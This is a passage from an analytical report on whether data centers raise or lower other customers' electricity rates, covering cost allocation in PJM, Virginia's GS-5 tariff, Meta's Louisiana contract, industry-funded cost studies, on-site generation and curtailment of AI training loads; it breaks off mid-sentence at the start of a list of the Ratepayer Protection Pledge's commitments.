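PJM's formula is based on the idea that a stronger regional network makes power cheaper and more reliable for everyone, and Martin and Peskoe concede that lines built for data centers may have some of these benefits. As Virginia's data centers grow, its utilities also account for more of the region's demand and so take on a larger share of the cost.

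That correction does not happen if the data centers never open. AEP Ohio proposed a tariff that would require data centers to pay for at least 90 percent of their maximum demand for ten years. Neighboring utilities objected that this would protect AEP's customers but not theirs. If AEP built regional lines for data centers that never came, PJM would still bill the neighbors for part of the cost, and AEP's share would not rise to make up for it.

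Local lines can have the same problem within one state. In July 2024, Dominion asked for permission to build a $23 million project for a new data center. The Virginia commission's staff found that the project would probably not be needed without the data center, yet households would pay about half of its cost under the rates then in force. In Ohio, the utility AES planned to put the cost of upgrades for one data center into general transmission rates and recover it from the data center through a separate state tariff. The state's consumer advocate called the language meant to protect other customers "unacceptably ambiguous". FERC approved the contract anyway because it considered the objection premature.

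A data center can also lower its transmission charges by running backup generators during the hours used to calculate those charges, as some large customers do in Texas. This benefits everyone if the utility planned a smaller grid because it expected the data center to do this. If the utility built for the full load, other customers have to cover the charges the data center avoids. A minimum demand charge largely prevents this cost shift.

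Some data centers want to avoid the charges entirely by connecting directly to an existing power plant. Exelon, which owns utilities but no power plants, estimated that one such arrangement would shift between $58 million and $140 million in costs to other customers. Constellation, the largest owner of American nuclear plants, and other generators replied that nobody's rates would go up. They said other customers would only miss out on a reduction they might have received if the data center had become a regular customer. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Exelon compares the arrangement with ordinary service and Constellation compares it with no data center.

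However strict Virginia's GS-5 is, it cannot change how PJM divides regional costs among utilities, so it does little for a household in Maryland.

### Building for profit and for forecasts

Data center growth is very attractive to a utility's shareholders because it gives the utility more to build. Indiana Michigan Power expected data centers to raise its peak demand from 2,800 MW to 7,000 MW and estimated that it could spend as much as $17 billion on new power plants. At the 7 percent return used in earlier examples, customers would owe investors about $1.2 billion in the first year.

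Amazon, which had an interest in shorter contracts, made a similar criticism in the Indiana case. It argued that the utility could buy power from other generators or from PJM's markets more efficiently than it could build plants, and that the utility's proposed 20-year contracts would leave data centers with nearly all the risk and shareholders with all the profit. The utility answered that a 20-year term and a 90 percent minimum payment would keep data centers' payments reasonably in line with its investments. Consumer advocates generally supported strict terms but wanted stronger ones in case a large data center closed.

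Amazon and the consumer advocates both distrusted the utility's plans but disagreed about who should bear the risk. A large-load tariff assigns that risk without removing the utility's incentive to build. A high minimum charge may even strengthen the incentive, because it makes the utility less likely to be left with a plant nobody is paying for.

The incentive matters most when demand is uncertain. In January 2024, one consultancy expected 16 gigawatts of new American data center demand by 2030, and by the end of the year some forecasts had reached 65 gigawatts. Oncor, a Texas utility, announced 82 gigawatts of potential data center load, about equal to the whole ERCOT market's peak demand that year. Martin and Peskoe point out that high forecasts appeal to a utility's investors, and that several utilities may count the same project.

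Utilities answer that signed contracts, collateral and exit fees protect other customers if the data centers never arrive. These terms work well when a utility secures them before it builds, but they do not protect customers from a PJM capacity auction, where the demand forecast alone can raise the price.

### Virginia's estimate of higher bills

Even a data center that arrives on time and stays for decades can raise other customers' rates if new power plants cost more than old ones. Suppose existing customers use 10 terawatt-hours a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a data center adds 5 terawatt-hours that cost 13 cents per kilowatt-hour to supply. If the commission pools the costs, everyone pays the average of 11 cents. The data center then pays $550 million for power that added $650 million to the total, and existing customers pay the other $100 million.

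This helps explain two findings from Virginia that seem to conflict. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's watchdog agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), found that data centers were paying the full cost of their service at the time, but that their growth would likely raise costs for other customers. According to Cardinal News (2024), this is because those customers would pay part of the capital cost of new power sources.

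The study estimated the increase for Dominion's residential customers at $14 to $37 a month by 2040, according to Axios' *Richmond's data center boom could raise your power bill* (2025). *The Rising Cost of Power* (2025), by the advocacy group Clean Virginia, emphasizes the upper figure, or $444 a year, and adds that the increase could reach $23 a month within five years.

The range assumes unconstrained demand, meaning that nothing slows the construction of data centers or their power supply. Virginia's electricity demand could then double within ten years, and JLARC considered it very difficult to build enough to meet it. The state would have to add solar power at twice the 2024 rate, add large gas plants at least as fast as in its busiest period, from 2012 to 2018, and secure more wind power than all the offshore sites secured so far could provide. The $37 at the top of the range therefore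 indicates what pooling could cost households if all this were built, and is not a forecast.

E3, the consulting firm that modeled the grid for the study, recommended long service commitments, possibly with larger minimum charges. GS-5 now has both, but these terms alone do not stop a commission from averaging the costs of expensive new plants and cheap old ones.

Consumer advocates in Indiana proposed a more direct solution called a firewall, in which the utility would build or buy power for data centers separately and charge them the whole cost. Separating the costs is difficult in practice. When NV Energy proposed its Clean Transition Tariff, the Nevada commission's staff found that other customers would still have to cover some of the revenue the utility lost when the customer paying for a new plant left its standard rate. In February 2025, NV Energy agreed to change the proposal and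 postpone some of the cost allocation questions.

### Meta's contract in Louisiana

Entergy Louisiana's contract for Meta's Hyperion campus comes close to shielding other customers from the campus's grid costs, but only for 15 years. On 20 August 2025, the Louisiana Public Service Commission voted 4–1 to let Entergy build the campus's first three gas plants. Environmental, consumer and industrial groups had objected, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). The Center Square reports that the commission's staff, Walmart and the Sierra Club supported the settlement. The plants were estimated to cost $3.2 billion, and a new transmission line another $550 million, according to The Lens.

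The vote also fits Martin and Peskoe's account of political pressure. The commission sped up its decision after Entergy warned that Meta might build in another state, according to a Citigroup analysis cited in Energy Connects' *Entergy to Build Three Gas Plants for Meta’s Biggest Data Center*.

Entergy's customer is formally Laidley LLC, a company that Meta created for the project. Miller (2026) describes the terms in *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC*, written on behalf of two groups that opposed the plan, the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Laidley pays directly for transmission improvements. It also owes minimum monthly charges, and termination payments if it leaves early. Entergy says the minimum charges will cover the yearly revenue requirement of the new equipment for as long as the contract lasts.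 The contract runs for 15 years, with up to three five-year extensions, while Entergy will depreciate the plants over 30 years.

If Entergy recovers the $3.2 billion evenly over 30 years, and none of Laidley's advance payments go toward the plants, $1.6 billion will remain unrecovered when the first contract ends. Entergy argued that it was reasonable to expect a customer with so much invested in the site to stay. It also said it could decline to renew the contract if it doubted the customer's intentions, but Miller replies that this would only make other customers start paying sooner.

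Whether Entergy's other customers would lose money depends on how much power Louisiana needs in the early 2040s. The remaining $1.6 billion is about $700 per kilowatt of capacity, half the original cost. If Entergy needed more power by then, these customers would be getting working plants at a good price; otherwise, they would be paying for plants they had no use for. Neither side can know this now, but the contract leaves the risk with these customers rather than Meta.

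#### Who stands behind the contract

Two months after the vote, Meta announced a joint venture to own the data center and Laidley. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital took 80 percent, and Meta kept 20 percent. Meta rents the campus under a series of four-year leases and could leave as early as 2033. Miller asked the commission to investigate, arguing that the 15-year term now offered no protection and that Meta's guaranty might not be enforceable because Meta was no longer Laidley's parent.

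The Louisiana Public Service Commission heard both sides in February 2026 (*LPSC B&E Open Session*, 2026). Entergy's Larry Hand testified that Laidley was still bound for 15 years whatever Meta did with its lease. Hand agreed with Miller that the existing guaranty covered only construction payments. He said Meta had to deliver another guaranty covering the service contract before that contract took effect, and that Entergy would not supply power without it. He expected the contract to take effect in December 2026. Until then, he said, Laidley's cash and the existing guaranty exceeded Entergy's spending by several hundred million dollars. Entergy's lawyer added that the guaranty's text did not require Meta to be Laidley's parent.

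A consultant for the commission's staff went further and said the settlement put all the risk on Entergy and none on its customers. The staff's lawyer said she had read a legal opinion confirming that the guaranty was enforceable, though nobody had placed the opinion in the record. Miller objected that her clients had therefore been denied the chance to question it. The commission took no action, as the staff had recommended. Even Davante Lewis, the one commissioner who had voted against the plants, said the guaranty appeared to offer significant protection.

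Entergy's argument was stronger. A tenant's right to leave a building does not cancel the owner's electricity contract, so Miller overstated the effect of the four-year leases. But Laidley has little besides the data center, so the contract is only as strong as Meta's guaranty, whose cap is not public. The consultant's claim is also too broad. Entergy would be responsible if it failed to collect a guaranty or enforce the contract. It would be much harder to hold Entergy responsible for the balance left after year 15, because the commission approved the plan knowing the contract's length.

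#### What the public can check

Louisiana's process was more open than most of those Martin and Peskoe reviewed, because opponents took part and saw the service agreement. But it still gives some support to their concerns about a utility's influence over its regulator. WBHM's *Tracked changes* (2026) reports that an Entergy executive wrote the motion the commissioners adopted when they approved the settlement. McEwen's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling that would force Meta to turn over key* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the commission voted 3–1 against an independent judge's recommendation to make information on Meta's jobs and power demand available through subpoenas.

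Hawkins (2026) reports in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval for seven* that at least one of the three plants is now over its original budget. Laidley will pay for the overrun during the contract if its minimum charges rise with the actual cost. Any part of the overrun still unpaid after 15 years would add to the balance left for other customers.

In March 2026, Entergy and Meta agreed on seven more gas plants, for a total of ten with 7.5 gigawatts of capacity. Fortune (2026) calculates that this would expand Louisiana's grid capacity by more than 30 percent. The companies said that Meta would pay the full cost and that other customers would save $2.65 billion (Shreveport-Bossier Journal, *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement*, 2026). The commission voted 4–1 in April to fast-track the application and plans to decide on 16 December. Opponents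 have asked a judge to stop the December vote, saying the commission adopted its fast-track process without telling the public (Hawkins, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote on Entergy's Meta gas*, 2026).

If all ten plants cost as much per megawatt as the original estimate for the first three, the total would be about $10.6 billion. With the same 15-year contract and 30-year depreciation, about $5.3 billion would not yet be depreciated when the contract ended.

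## The case that data centers lower rates for other customers

Entergy's claim that Meta's expansion will save other customers $2.65 billion rests on an argument that utilities make across the country. A power line costs about the same whether it is busy or idle, so a new customer that pays toward it leaves less for everyone else to pay. Bob Frenzel, chief executive of the utility Xcel Energy, said that when more production goes through a fixed asset, "the rate for everybody comes down". James Chavez, who leads the South Carolina Power Team, an economic development group, said that Google contributed as much to fixed costs in 2024 as 136,000 homes did.

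Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026) collect these and similar statements in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*. They work for the consulting firm E3, which has produced most of the detailed studies on this side of the debate. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for this study and reviewed it before publication.

Other customers gain only if a data center pays more than the cost it adds, and utilities give several reasons to expect this. A data center buys power around the clock, so it brings in a lot of revenue for each megawatt of equipment. It often pays in advance for its own substation and connecting line, and it also pays surcharges for public programs whose cost does not depend on how much electricity it uses. Bertolacini and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW customer of Dominion would have contributed about $3.5 million in 2023 to a regional carbon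 program and $1 million to the state's renewable energy requirement.

In March 2026, several technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which commits them to pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure their data centers need. Anthropic had separately promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers. It is unclear how anyone would enforce these promises. A company that paid exactly the cost it added would also not lower other customers' rates.

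### What counts as a cost shift

In response to Martin and Peskoe, Beer and colleagues argue that regulators review special contracts even when the public cannot see the price, that commissions can update outdated cost shares, and that deposits, minimum charges and exit fees cover the risk that a data center never opens. They reviewed 11 studies and found no quantitative evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers. But they acknowledge that research is limited and that many of the new contract terms have yet to go through a rate case at scale.

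The point about confidential contracts is the weakest, because Martin and Peskoe complained that commissions often approve these contracts with little analysis. The point about cost shares is stronger, because a commission can fix that problem whenever it chooses.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cost shift. Beer and colleagues say one occurs only when a commission fails to charge customers for the costs they cause. If data centers make power scarce and raise its price for everyone, households pay more, but no cost has shifted under this definition. Both sides can therefore be right about the same bill. A more useful question for households is whether their rates are higher or lower than they would have been without the data center, which E3 has tried to answer for individual sites.

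### Amazon's data centers at four utilities

*Tailored for Scale* (Riu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examines Amazon data centers served by Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) in California, Umatilla Electric Cooperative in Oregon, Dominion in Virginia and Entergy in Mississippi. Amazon paid for the study, supplied much of the data and reviewed the analysis before publication.

To estimate revenue, the researchers applied each utility's rates to the data centers' hourly power use and checked the results against actual bills where they had them. They then estimated the extra (marginal) cost of serving each site, including energy, generating capacity, transmission and the utility's return on its investment. They left out equipment that Amazon had paid for in advance, since other customers owe nothing for it.

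For 2025, they found an average surplus of $33,500 per megawatt, or about $3.4 million for a 100 MW data center. None of the four utilities showed a shortfall. At a load factor of 85 percent, the surplus is about 0.45 cents per kilowatt-hour the data center buys. Spread over a utility's 10 terawatt-hours of sales to other customers, $3.4 million would save a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month about 34 cents a month.

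The 2025 estimate generally assumes that the utility can serve the data center with existing plants and lines. For 2030, the researchers assumed new construction. The surplus was $60,650 per megawatt if new gas plants supplied all the power, and $33,250 if the utility built the same gas capacity plus an equal amount of solar.

The surplus could nearly double once the utility has to build, likely in part because the study raises the energy and capacity parts of the data center's rates in line with forecast market prices. Many other customers would also pay those higher prices, so a larger surplus in 2030 does not mean that their bills would be lower than in 2025.

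The study is good evidence that these Amazon sites were not receiving a subsidy through their own bills. It is much weaker evidence about data centers as a group, because it looks at each site in isolation and leaves out any effect on the market price of power. Riu and colleagues note that some costs, including those of new power plants and of capacity in PJM, rose after they completed the original analysis, but they expect the general result to hold.

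### A 100 MW data center under GS-5

Bertolacini and colleagues, whose study CloudHQ funded, tested a harder case, in which Dominion had no spare capacity when a hypothetical 100 MW data center signed up for GS-5. In their base case, PJM's markets supply 60 percent of the power, and new solar, gas, wind and batteries supply 10 percent each. They compared lifetime costs and revenues in 2025 dollars, discounting later amounts.

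| Supply for the data center | Cost to serve | Revenue | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-cost mix | $670 million | $836 million | $166 million gain |
| Base case | $799 million | $836 million | $37 million gain |
| Higher-cost mix | $927 million | $836 million | $92 million loss |

In the base case, the gain is $0.000027 per kilowatt-hour, or less than 3 cents a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. It would disappear if costs were 5 percent higher than expected.

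The revenue estimate is also uncertain. More than half of the revenue comes from riders, which are separate charges for items such as fuel and new power plants. Dominion had not yet set the riders for GS-5, so the researchers used those of an older rate class. The listed revenue components are $236 million in demand charges, $44 million in energy charges and $456 million in riders. These add up to $736 million, $100 million less than the stated total. One of the components may be a misprint, but the gap is larger than the whole gain.

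Riders can differ greatly between utilities. Latitude Media's *How much will utilities actually earn from large load tariffs* reports RMI's analysis of a 300 MW data center under several tariffs. The utilities PGE and Evergy Kansas would each collect just over $100 million in demand and energy charges, but PGE would collect over $114 million more than Evergy in riders and adjustments. A result for Dominion therefore cannot be applied to a utility with different riders, even if their contract terms are similar.

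Bertolacini and colleagues also illustrate the value of steady demand with an example in which a utility builds $5 billion of new power plants. They divide this cost by the utility's total yearly sales, including 100 terawatt-hours to existing customers, and get $45 per megawatt-hour if the new customers have a load factor of 25 percent and $36 if it is 90 percent. The example shows that steady customers lead to a lower cost per megawatt-hour than unsteady ones who require the same plants, but not that rates fall, because the utility would not have needed the $5 billion of plants without the new customers.

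### When new supply costs more than old

The fixed-cost argument is strongest where a utility has spare plants and lines. As that capacity runs out, new data centers require more construction. The first in an area may need little more than fuel and a connection, while the tenth may need a new power plant and a regional transmission line. Bertolacini and colleagues acknowledge that a 1 GW campus is far more likely than a 100 MW site to require major regional upgrades. Many frontier training sites are that large, so the 100 MW result is a poor guide to them.

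Once the utility has to build, the argument holds only if new equipment costs no more than the old, which is increasingly unlikely. Beer and colleagues report that supply shortages have pushed equipment prices up faster than inflation, and that the cost of new turbines has discouraged developers from building plants in PJM. Riu and colleagues also cite import tariffs and the expected end of federal tax credits for wind and solar as reasons for higher costs. In the GS-5 study, the higher-cost mix is only 16 percent more expensive than the base case, but it turns a gain of $37 million into a loss of $92 million.

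A utility can avoid the loss by charging the data center directly for the new equipment, as consumer advocates proposed in Indiana, but other customers then gain less from the data center's arrival.

Direct charges do not address the increase in PJM's capacity price, which neither E3 study counts as a cost to other customers. Beer and colleagues estimate that a 3.2-gigawatt increase in forecast peak demand, mostly from data centers, added $121 per megawatt per day to the price in the 2025/2026 auction. That is about half of the total increase, or $3.80 per megawatt per day for every 100 megawatts of new demand. Across PJM's forecast peak of 153 gigawatts, $3.80 per megawatt per day comes to about $210 million a year, more than 60 times the $3.4 million surplus that Riu and colleagues found for a typical Amazon data center.

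This comparison exaggerates the harm in some ways. Supply was unusually tight in that auction, a price cap has limited later ones, and utilities that own power plants get some of the money back. Higher prices should eventually attract new plants. But even a small fraction of $210 million would outweigh the surplus, so a study that leaves out the market price cannot show whether data centers in PJM lower other customers' bills.

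### When the load is late or leaves

A data center has to stay long enough to pay for what the utility built. Bertolacini and colleagues calculate that Dominion would recover its investment in 100 MW of capacity in about 13 years from a data center and about 16 years from homes. The faster recovery supports the case for steady customers, but GS-5 requires a contract of only 14 years, including the ramp. A data center that opened two years late or used much less power than planned might be free to leave before it had repaid the investment.

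Equipment shortages make such a mismatch more likely because a utility has to order turbines and transformers years ahead, often before it knows how much power a campus will use. The data center cannot start paying for power if that equipment arrives late, and if the data center itself is late, the utility has a finished plant that brings in too little revenue, apart from any minimum charges.

The study also considers a data center that never opens after Dominion has spent $415 million to serve it. Under the previous tariff, other customers could have had to pay the whole amount. The study calculates that under GS-5, an exit fee of $215 million and collateral of $142 million would reduce the loss by 86 percent, to $57 million.

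This is probably too optimistic, because it treats the collateral as an extra payment. If the customer pays the $215 million exit fee, Dominion has no reason to keep the collateral as well, and $200 million remains uncovered. If the customer is bankrupt and Dominion can collect only the collateral, $273 million remains uncovered. GS-5 would then reduce the loss by somewhere between a third and a half. That is still a large improvement, and Dominion could probably reuse some of the equipment.

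### When rates lag behind costs

A surplus does not reach other customers automatically. If a data center pays more than it costs to serve between rate cases, the utility may keep the difference until the commission sets new rates. Riu and colleagues say that the utility decides how to use the surplus, subject to the commission's approval.

Delays in updating cost shares can also hurt other customers. Commissions usually divide costs using past demand data, which soon become outdated when data centers are growing quickly. Suppose data centers accounted for 20 percent of peak demand in the year a commission studied but now account for 30 percent. If the commission uses the old share to divide $100 million of new transmission costs, it assigns data centers $20 million instead of $30 million. Other customers pay the extra $10 million until the commission updates the figures.

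E3's modeling for JLARC's Virginia study accounted for this problem. As Beer and colleagues summarize it, the modeling found that rapid growth could leave data centers paying too little, and other customers too much, until rates are reset. It also found that large-scale growth was unlikely to lower rates in the near term unless new plants and lines were built before or alongside it.

The same firm found that individual data centers produce a surplus but that data centers as a group would likely raise rates. A public agency paid for the less favorable study, but the difference in scope explains much of the gap. Existing capacity can supply one more data center without noticeably affecting the price of power, but not a doubling of a state's demand.

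### What utilities have promised

Entergy Mississippi has made one of the clearest promises to other customers. Its chief executive, Haley Fisackerly, said that the price Amazon pays must benefit them, and that Amazon would fund nearly half of the grid improvements they would otherwise have paid for. About a third of the utility's power plants are at or near retirement age, so it had to spend heavily anyway. According to Riu and colleagues, the company had expected rates to rise by 8 to 10 percent a year and now expects 3 to 4 percent. It also attributed the lack of a rate adjustment in 2025 to Amazon's payments.

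If the difference lasted five years, a $100 monthly bill would reach about $154 at 9 percent a year and $119 at 3.5 percent, so customers would still pay more than they do now even if Entergy is right. But both forecasts are Entergy's own, and nobody can observe what rates would have been without Amazon. Mississippi's commission can no longer review such contracts, so customers have no commission order to check the promise against.

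Energy Central reports that subsidiaries of DTE Energy and Southern Company have filed for multi-year freezes of residential rates, but it does not link the freezes to data center revenue. A freeze would be weak evidence for the fixed-cost argument unless the commission's order also covered riders and prevented the utility from collecting postponed costs later. Beer and colleagues cite forecasts that growth will cut residential bills in Georgia by $8.50 a month from 2029 to 2031, and that new data center contracts will reduce residential costs in Michigan by 8 percent. Whether customers receive these savings depends on future rate cases.

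PG&E says growth in large loads has helped it cut rates four times in two years, and that each new gigawatt can lower bills by about 1 percent. The claim is plausible for a utility with high fixed costs, since a new customer that pays full rates covers a share of those costs. But in May 2025, PG&E was still waiting for the 8.7 gigawatts of data center demand it expected, so most of the promised benefit had not yet arrived.

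In its 2025 rate case, Dominion told Virginia's utility commission that revenue from data centers should lower average costs over time and ease the pressure on rates. In the same case, it asked for its first increase in base rates since 1992, partly to pay for grid upgrades to serve growth. In the order that created GS-5, the commission accepted only part of Dominion's forecast of data center spending and did not treat growth as a guaranteed saving.

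Dominion says that data centers may need a large investment at first, but that the equipment becomes cheaper as it depreciates. For the $1 billion plant in the earlier example, depreciation and return together fall from $95 million a year to $60 million after 20 years. A data center that pays a steady price is therefore most likely to lower other customers' rates late in the plant's life, after a 14-year contract has ended.

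## The case that data centers should supply themselves or accept interruption

A data center in PJM can pay every charge on its bill and still raise the capacity price for everyone else. Some companies and officials doubt that any way of dividing such costs will satisfy everyone, so they want new data centers to avoid adding to them. Data centers could do this by paying for new power plants, generating their own electricity, or using less grid power when supply is short.

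If a data center brings as much new capacity as it needs, or if PJM can count on it to switch off at the peak, the price in the capacity market stays roughly the same, so nobody has to decide who should pay for an increase.

Technology companies also have a political reason to pay. Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) says that asking the public to help cover AI's electricity costs would be "unfair and politically unrealistic" when the industry is so profitable.

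### Paying for new plants through the utility

The least disruptive option is for the data center to remain an ordinary grid customer and pay for the plants that its utility builds or contracts for. Meta's agreement with Entergy Louisiana works this way. S&P Global reports that Michigan regulators approved nearly 1.4 gigawatts of storage contracts for the utility DTE Electric to help power an Oracle data center. Batteries help meet peak demand, but other plants must generate the electricity that charges them.

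Microsoft says it has contracted for 7.9 gigawatts of new generation in the Midwestern market run by the grid operator MISO, more than double its current consumption. How much this helps other customers depends on the type of plant. Solar panels produce nothing on a winter evening, when a data center draws as much power as it does at noon.

The plants also have to be new. A data center that buys the output of an existing plant leaves less for everyone else, unless the plant would otherwise have closed. Paying through the utility, as Meta agreed to do in Louisiana, protects other customers only while the contract lasts.

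### Generating power on site

Plans for behind-the-meter power have grown quickly, but actual generation has grown slowly. In February 2026, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 46 data centers that planned to build a combined 56 gigawatts of their own generation. Nearly three quarters of the planned equipment would run on natural gas, according to Axios' *The AI boom is making natural gas great again* (2026). A few months later, an updated edition of *Bypassing the Grid* counted 59 data centers and about 90 gigawatts, more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the country.

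| Status in mid-2026 | Projects | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW | 36% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW | 1.2% |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW | 2.2% |

xAI's two Colossus sites near Memphis accounted for three quarters of the operating capacity. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* projected that the total would reach about 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 gigawatts a year later. The range is wide because many projects lack permits, fuel or tenants. New Mexico, for example, blocked a gas pipeline that would have supplied Project Jupiter, a 2.45-gigawatt campus that Oracle is developing with OpenAI.

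Most developers cannot get the equipment that a utility would choose. The most efficient gas plants are combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat from a large turbine to generate more electricity. Some buyers of those turbines have to wait until the early 2030s, and only one project in Thomas's survey plans to use them. The others rely on truck-mounted generators, turbines derived from jet engines, and piston engines of a few megawatts each. Meta's site in El Paso will use 813 small generators to produce 366 MW.

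Some developers have chosen fuel cells, which make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction without burning it. Oracle and its partner switched Project Jupiter to fuel cells after residents opposed the original turbines.

Many of these sites also need batteries, because even some of the quickest gas engines take about seven seconds to go from zero to full output. That is too slow to follow the swings in power demand during AI training.

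Self-supply is often temporary. Meta's El Paso generators will serve only the data center for five years, after which the local utility will probably try to connect them to its grid. Meta is also building an off-grid gas plant for a data center in Bowling Green, Ohio, within a few hundred feet of a large substation. When such a site joins the grid, regulators face the same questions about shared costs they would have faced at the start.

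### Accepting interruption

A utility normally promises firm service, meaning it plans to supply the customer at all hours, including the system's peak. Under interruptible (non-firm) service, the customer agrees to cut its use when the grid operator tells it to. If the operator can rely on those cuts, it needs less new equipment to connect the customer.

FERC has approved an interruptible service for large loads in the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in 17 states from northern Texas to Montana. SPP ordinarily requires enough generation to serve a new load, and that generation may need grid upgrades that take years. Under the new service, called CHILLS, a data center can spend up to seven years using whatever transmission capacity is available while it acquires firm service, Utility Dive reports, but SPP can cut it off when lines are congested or during an emergency. SPP also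 has a 90-day study process for large loads that come with new generation or can rely on existing or planned plants, according to the American Public Power Association.

SPP's CHILLS is voluntary, unlike the PJM curtailment plan that FERC rejected in October. Texas has gone further than SPP with a 2025 law that lets ERCOT disconnect loads above 75 MW when the grid is under stress.

CHILLS lets a data center connect sooner, but it doesn't settle who pays for the upgrades SPP needs to supply that data center at peak demand once it moves to firm service. Permanent interruptible service would avoid more of that cost, but a company that has spent billions on a campus may not want to give up firm power.

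### How much new load the existing grid could take

The case for interruption rests largely on a study from Duke University. Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, used hourly demand from 2016 through 2024 in 22 grid areas that cover 95 percent of US peak demand. They added a constant new load to each area and assumed that it had to cut back whenever total demand would have exceeded the highest past peak for that season. They then looked for the largest load that stayed within a limit on the curtailment rate:

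curtailment rate = electricity the new load gives up in a year ÷ electricity it would use at full power all year

| Curtailment rate | New load | Hours with some curtailment | Average length of an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 a year | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 a year | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 a year | 2.5 hours |

At a curtailment rate of 0.25 percent, a 1,000 MW campus gives up 21,900 megawatt-hours a year, equivalent to about 22 hours with no power. If those cuts are spread over 85 hours, they average about a quarter of the campus's load. The new load keeps at least half its power in 88 percent of the hours with curtailment.

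These figures estimate spare generating capacity, not how much load the grid could connect. Norris and colleagues left out the limits of transmission lines and the time power plants need to start and change output. They also left out the reserve plants that utilities keep beyond the highest expected peak, which makes their estimate too low in that respect. The headroom they found in PJM at a 1 percent rate, about 24 gigawatts, is also less than the 30 gigawatts of data center growth PJM expects by 2030.

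The average cut also doesn't show how large the cut is in the worst hour. If existing demand already reaches the limit on the hottest afternoon of the year, any new load has to drop to zero in that hour. Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026) examined this problem in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, using a 16-region model of the national power system. They kept power plants and storage at 2024 levels and let the model place the new load wherever it would need the least curtailment.

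In the model, the grid could take on 10 gigawatts of new load without curtailment, mostly in regions where batteries could shift their output to the peak. At 50 gigawatts, curtailment reduced the new load's annual electricity use by less than 0.1 percent, and no region needed cuts in more than 20 hours of the year. But in 14 of the 16 regions, the load had to fall by more than 90 percent in at least one hour. At 100 gigawatts, curtailment rose to an average of 146 hours a year.

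Johnson and colleagues also tested 49 gigawatts of data center growth at the locations developers have announced, which differ from the model's. The region that includes Virginia would get about 13 gigawatts, compared with less than 4 under the model's placement, and its data centers would have to cut back in more than 550 hours a year. Wholesale energy there would cost about 7 percent more than under the model's placement, so other customers could pay more even if the data centers met every request to cut back.

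Johnson and colleagues call their results upper bounds, mainly because they ignored bottlenecks within each region. They also assumed that no region had spare capacity in 2024, which lowers the estimate. Their cost comparison favors interruption because, up to 150 gigawatts, running existing plants harder cost the power system less than building new ones. It leaves out what the data centers would spend on backup power or lose in computing.

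In September 2026, Google, Nvidia and the software company Emerald AI launched the AI Energy Management Alliance, which says that flexible operation could let the existing grid serve roughly 100 gigawatts of new load. The figure is close to the Duke estimate at a 0.5 percent rate, but about twice what Johnson and colleagues consider practical. *Shift or curtail?* (2026) points out that national totals also do not show where flexibility is needed on the network, or when a utility would otherwise have built the capacity that flexibility replaces.

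### Whether AI training can slow down or stop

Training is better suited to interruption than most computing because no user is waiting for an answer. A training run regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of its progress from which it can resume. The operator can also lower the power limit on each GPU and let the run continue more slowly. Because the GPUs in a large run work in lockstep, the operator has to limit all of them equally.

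Mishra, Omidi and Almassalkhi (2026), in *Job-Level Workload Allocation for Data Centers Under Flexible Interconnections*, model the loss of speed as follows:

relative speed = (reduced power limit ÷ normal power limit)^β

The exponent β is between 0 and 1 and is low for jobs that spend much of their time waiting for data. If the operator halves the power limit, a job with a β of 0.3 keeps 81 percent of its speed, while one with a β of 0.8 keeps 57 percent. The formula is an assumption, though it agrees with measurements showing that speed falls less than power.

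The computing lost during an interruption is worth far more than the electricity saved. Mishra and colleagues calculate that renting out an Nvidia H100 chip brings in $4,300 to $7,100 for each megawatt-hour the chip uses, compared with about $85 for industrial power. Those figures leave out cooling and other equipment. Thomas's estimate that an AI data center earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt works out to about $1,100 to $1,400 per megawatt-hour for the whole site. On either estimate, an ordinary discount on electricity would not persuade a data center to stop working.

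The total loss could still be small. At a curtailment rate of 0.25 percent, a 1,000 MW campus would give up $25 million to $30 million of its $10 billion to $12 billion in annual revenue. An earlier grid connection could easily be worth that much.

Mishra and colleagues also simulated a year at a data center with a peak of 100 MW, of which training and other deferrable jobs used 14 MW on average. Those jobs could cut their power use by 7.1 MW for half an hour, but by only 5.2 MW for four hours without missing their deadlines. Catching up on the delayed work took longer than the reduction itself, so a site that had just been through a long reduction could cut less power in the next one.

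Lost work and missed deadlines cost the simulated data center $6.3 million a year under the best method of choosing which jobs to slow. A 5 MW generator and a small battery reduced that cost by about 90 percent, not counting the price of the equipment. A campus used only for training could cut a much larger share of its load, because most of the simulated data center's power went to services that could not slow down.

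The field evidence is thinner. One operating AI data center cut its power by 25 percent for three hours, far less than the 90 percent or more that Johnson and colleagues found necessary in most regions. A training campus could make the deeper cut by saving a checkpoint and shutting down. To keep running, it would need enough generators or batteries for nearly its whole load, including much of the equipment that interruption was supposed to make unnecessary.

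A campus may also become less flexible over time. Norris and colleagues cite an estimate that answering users accounts for 60 percent of an AI model's annual energy use and training for 30 percent. If a company trains models at a site for a few years and then switches to serving customers there, the grid operator loses flexibility it may have planned on.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). It combines elements of all these approaches in five commitments:

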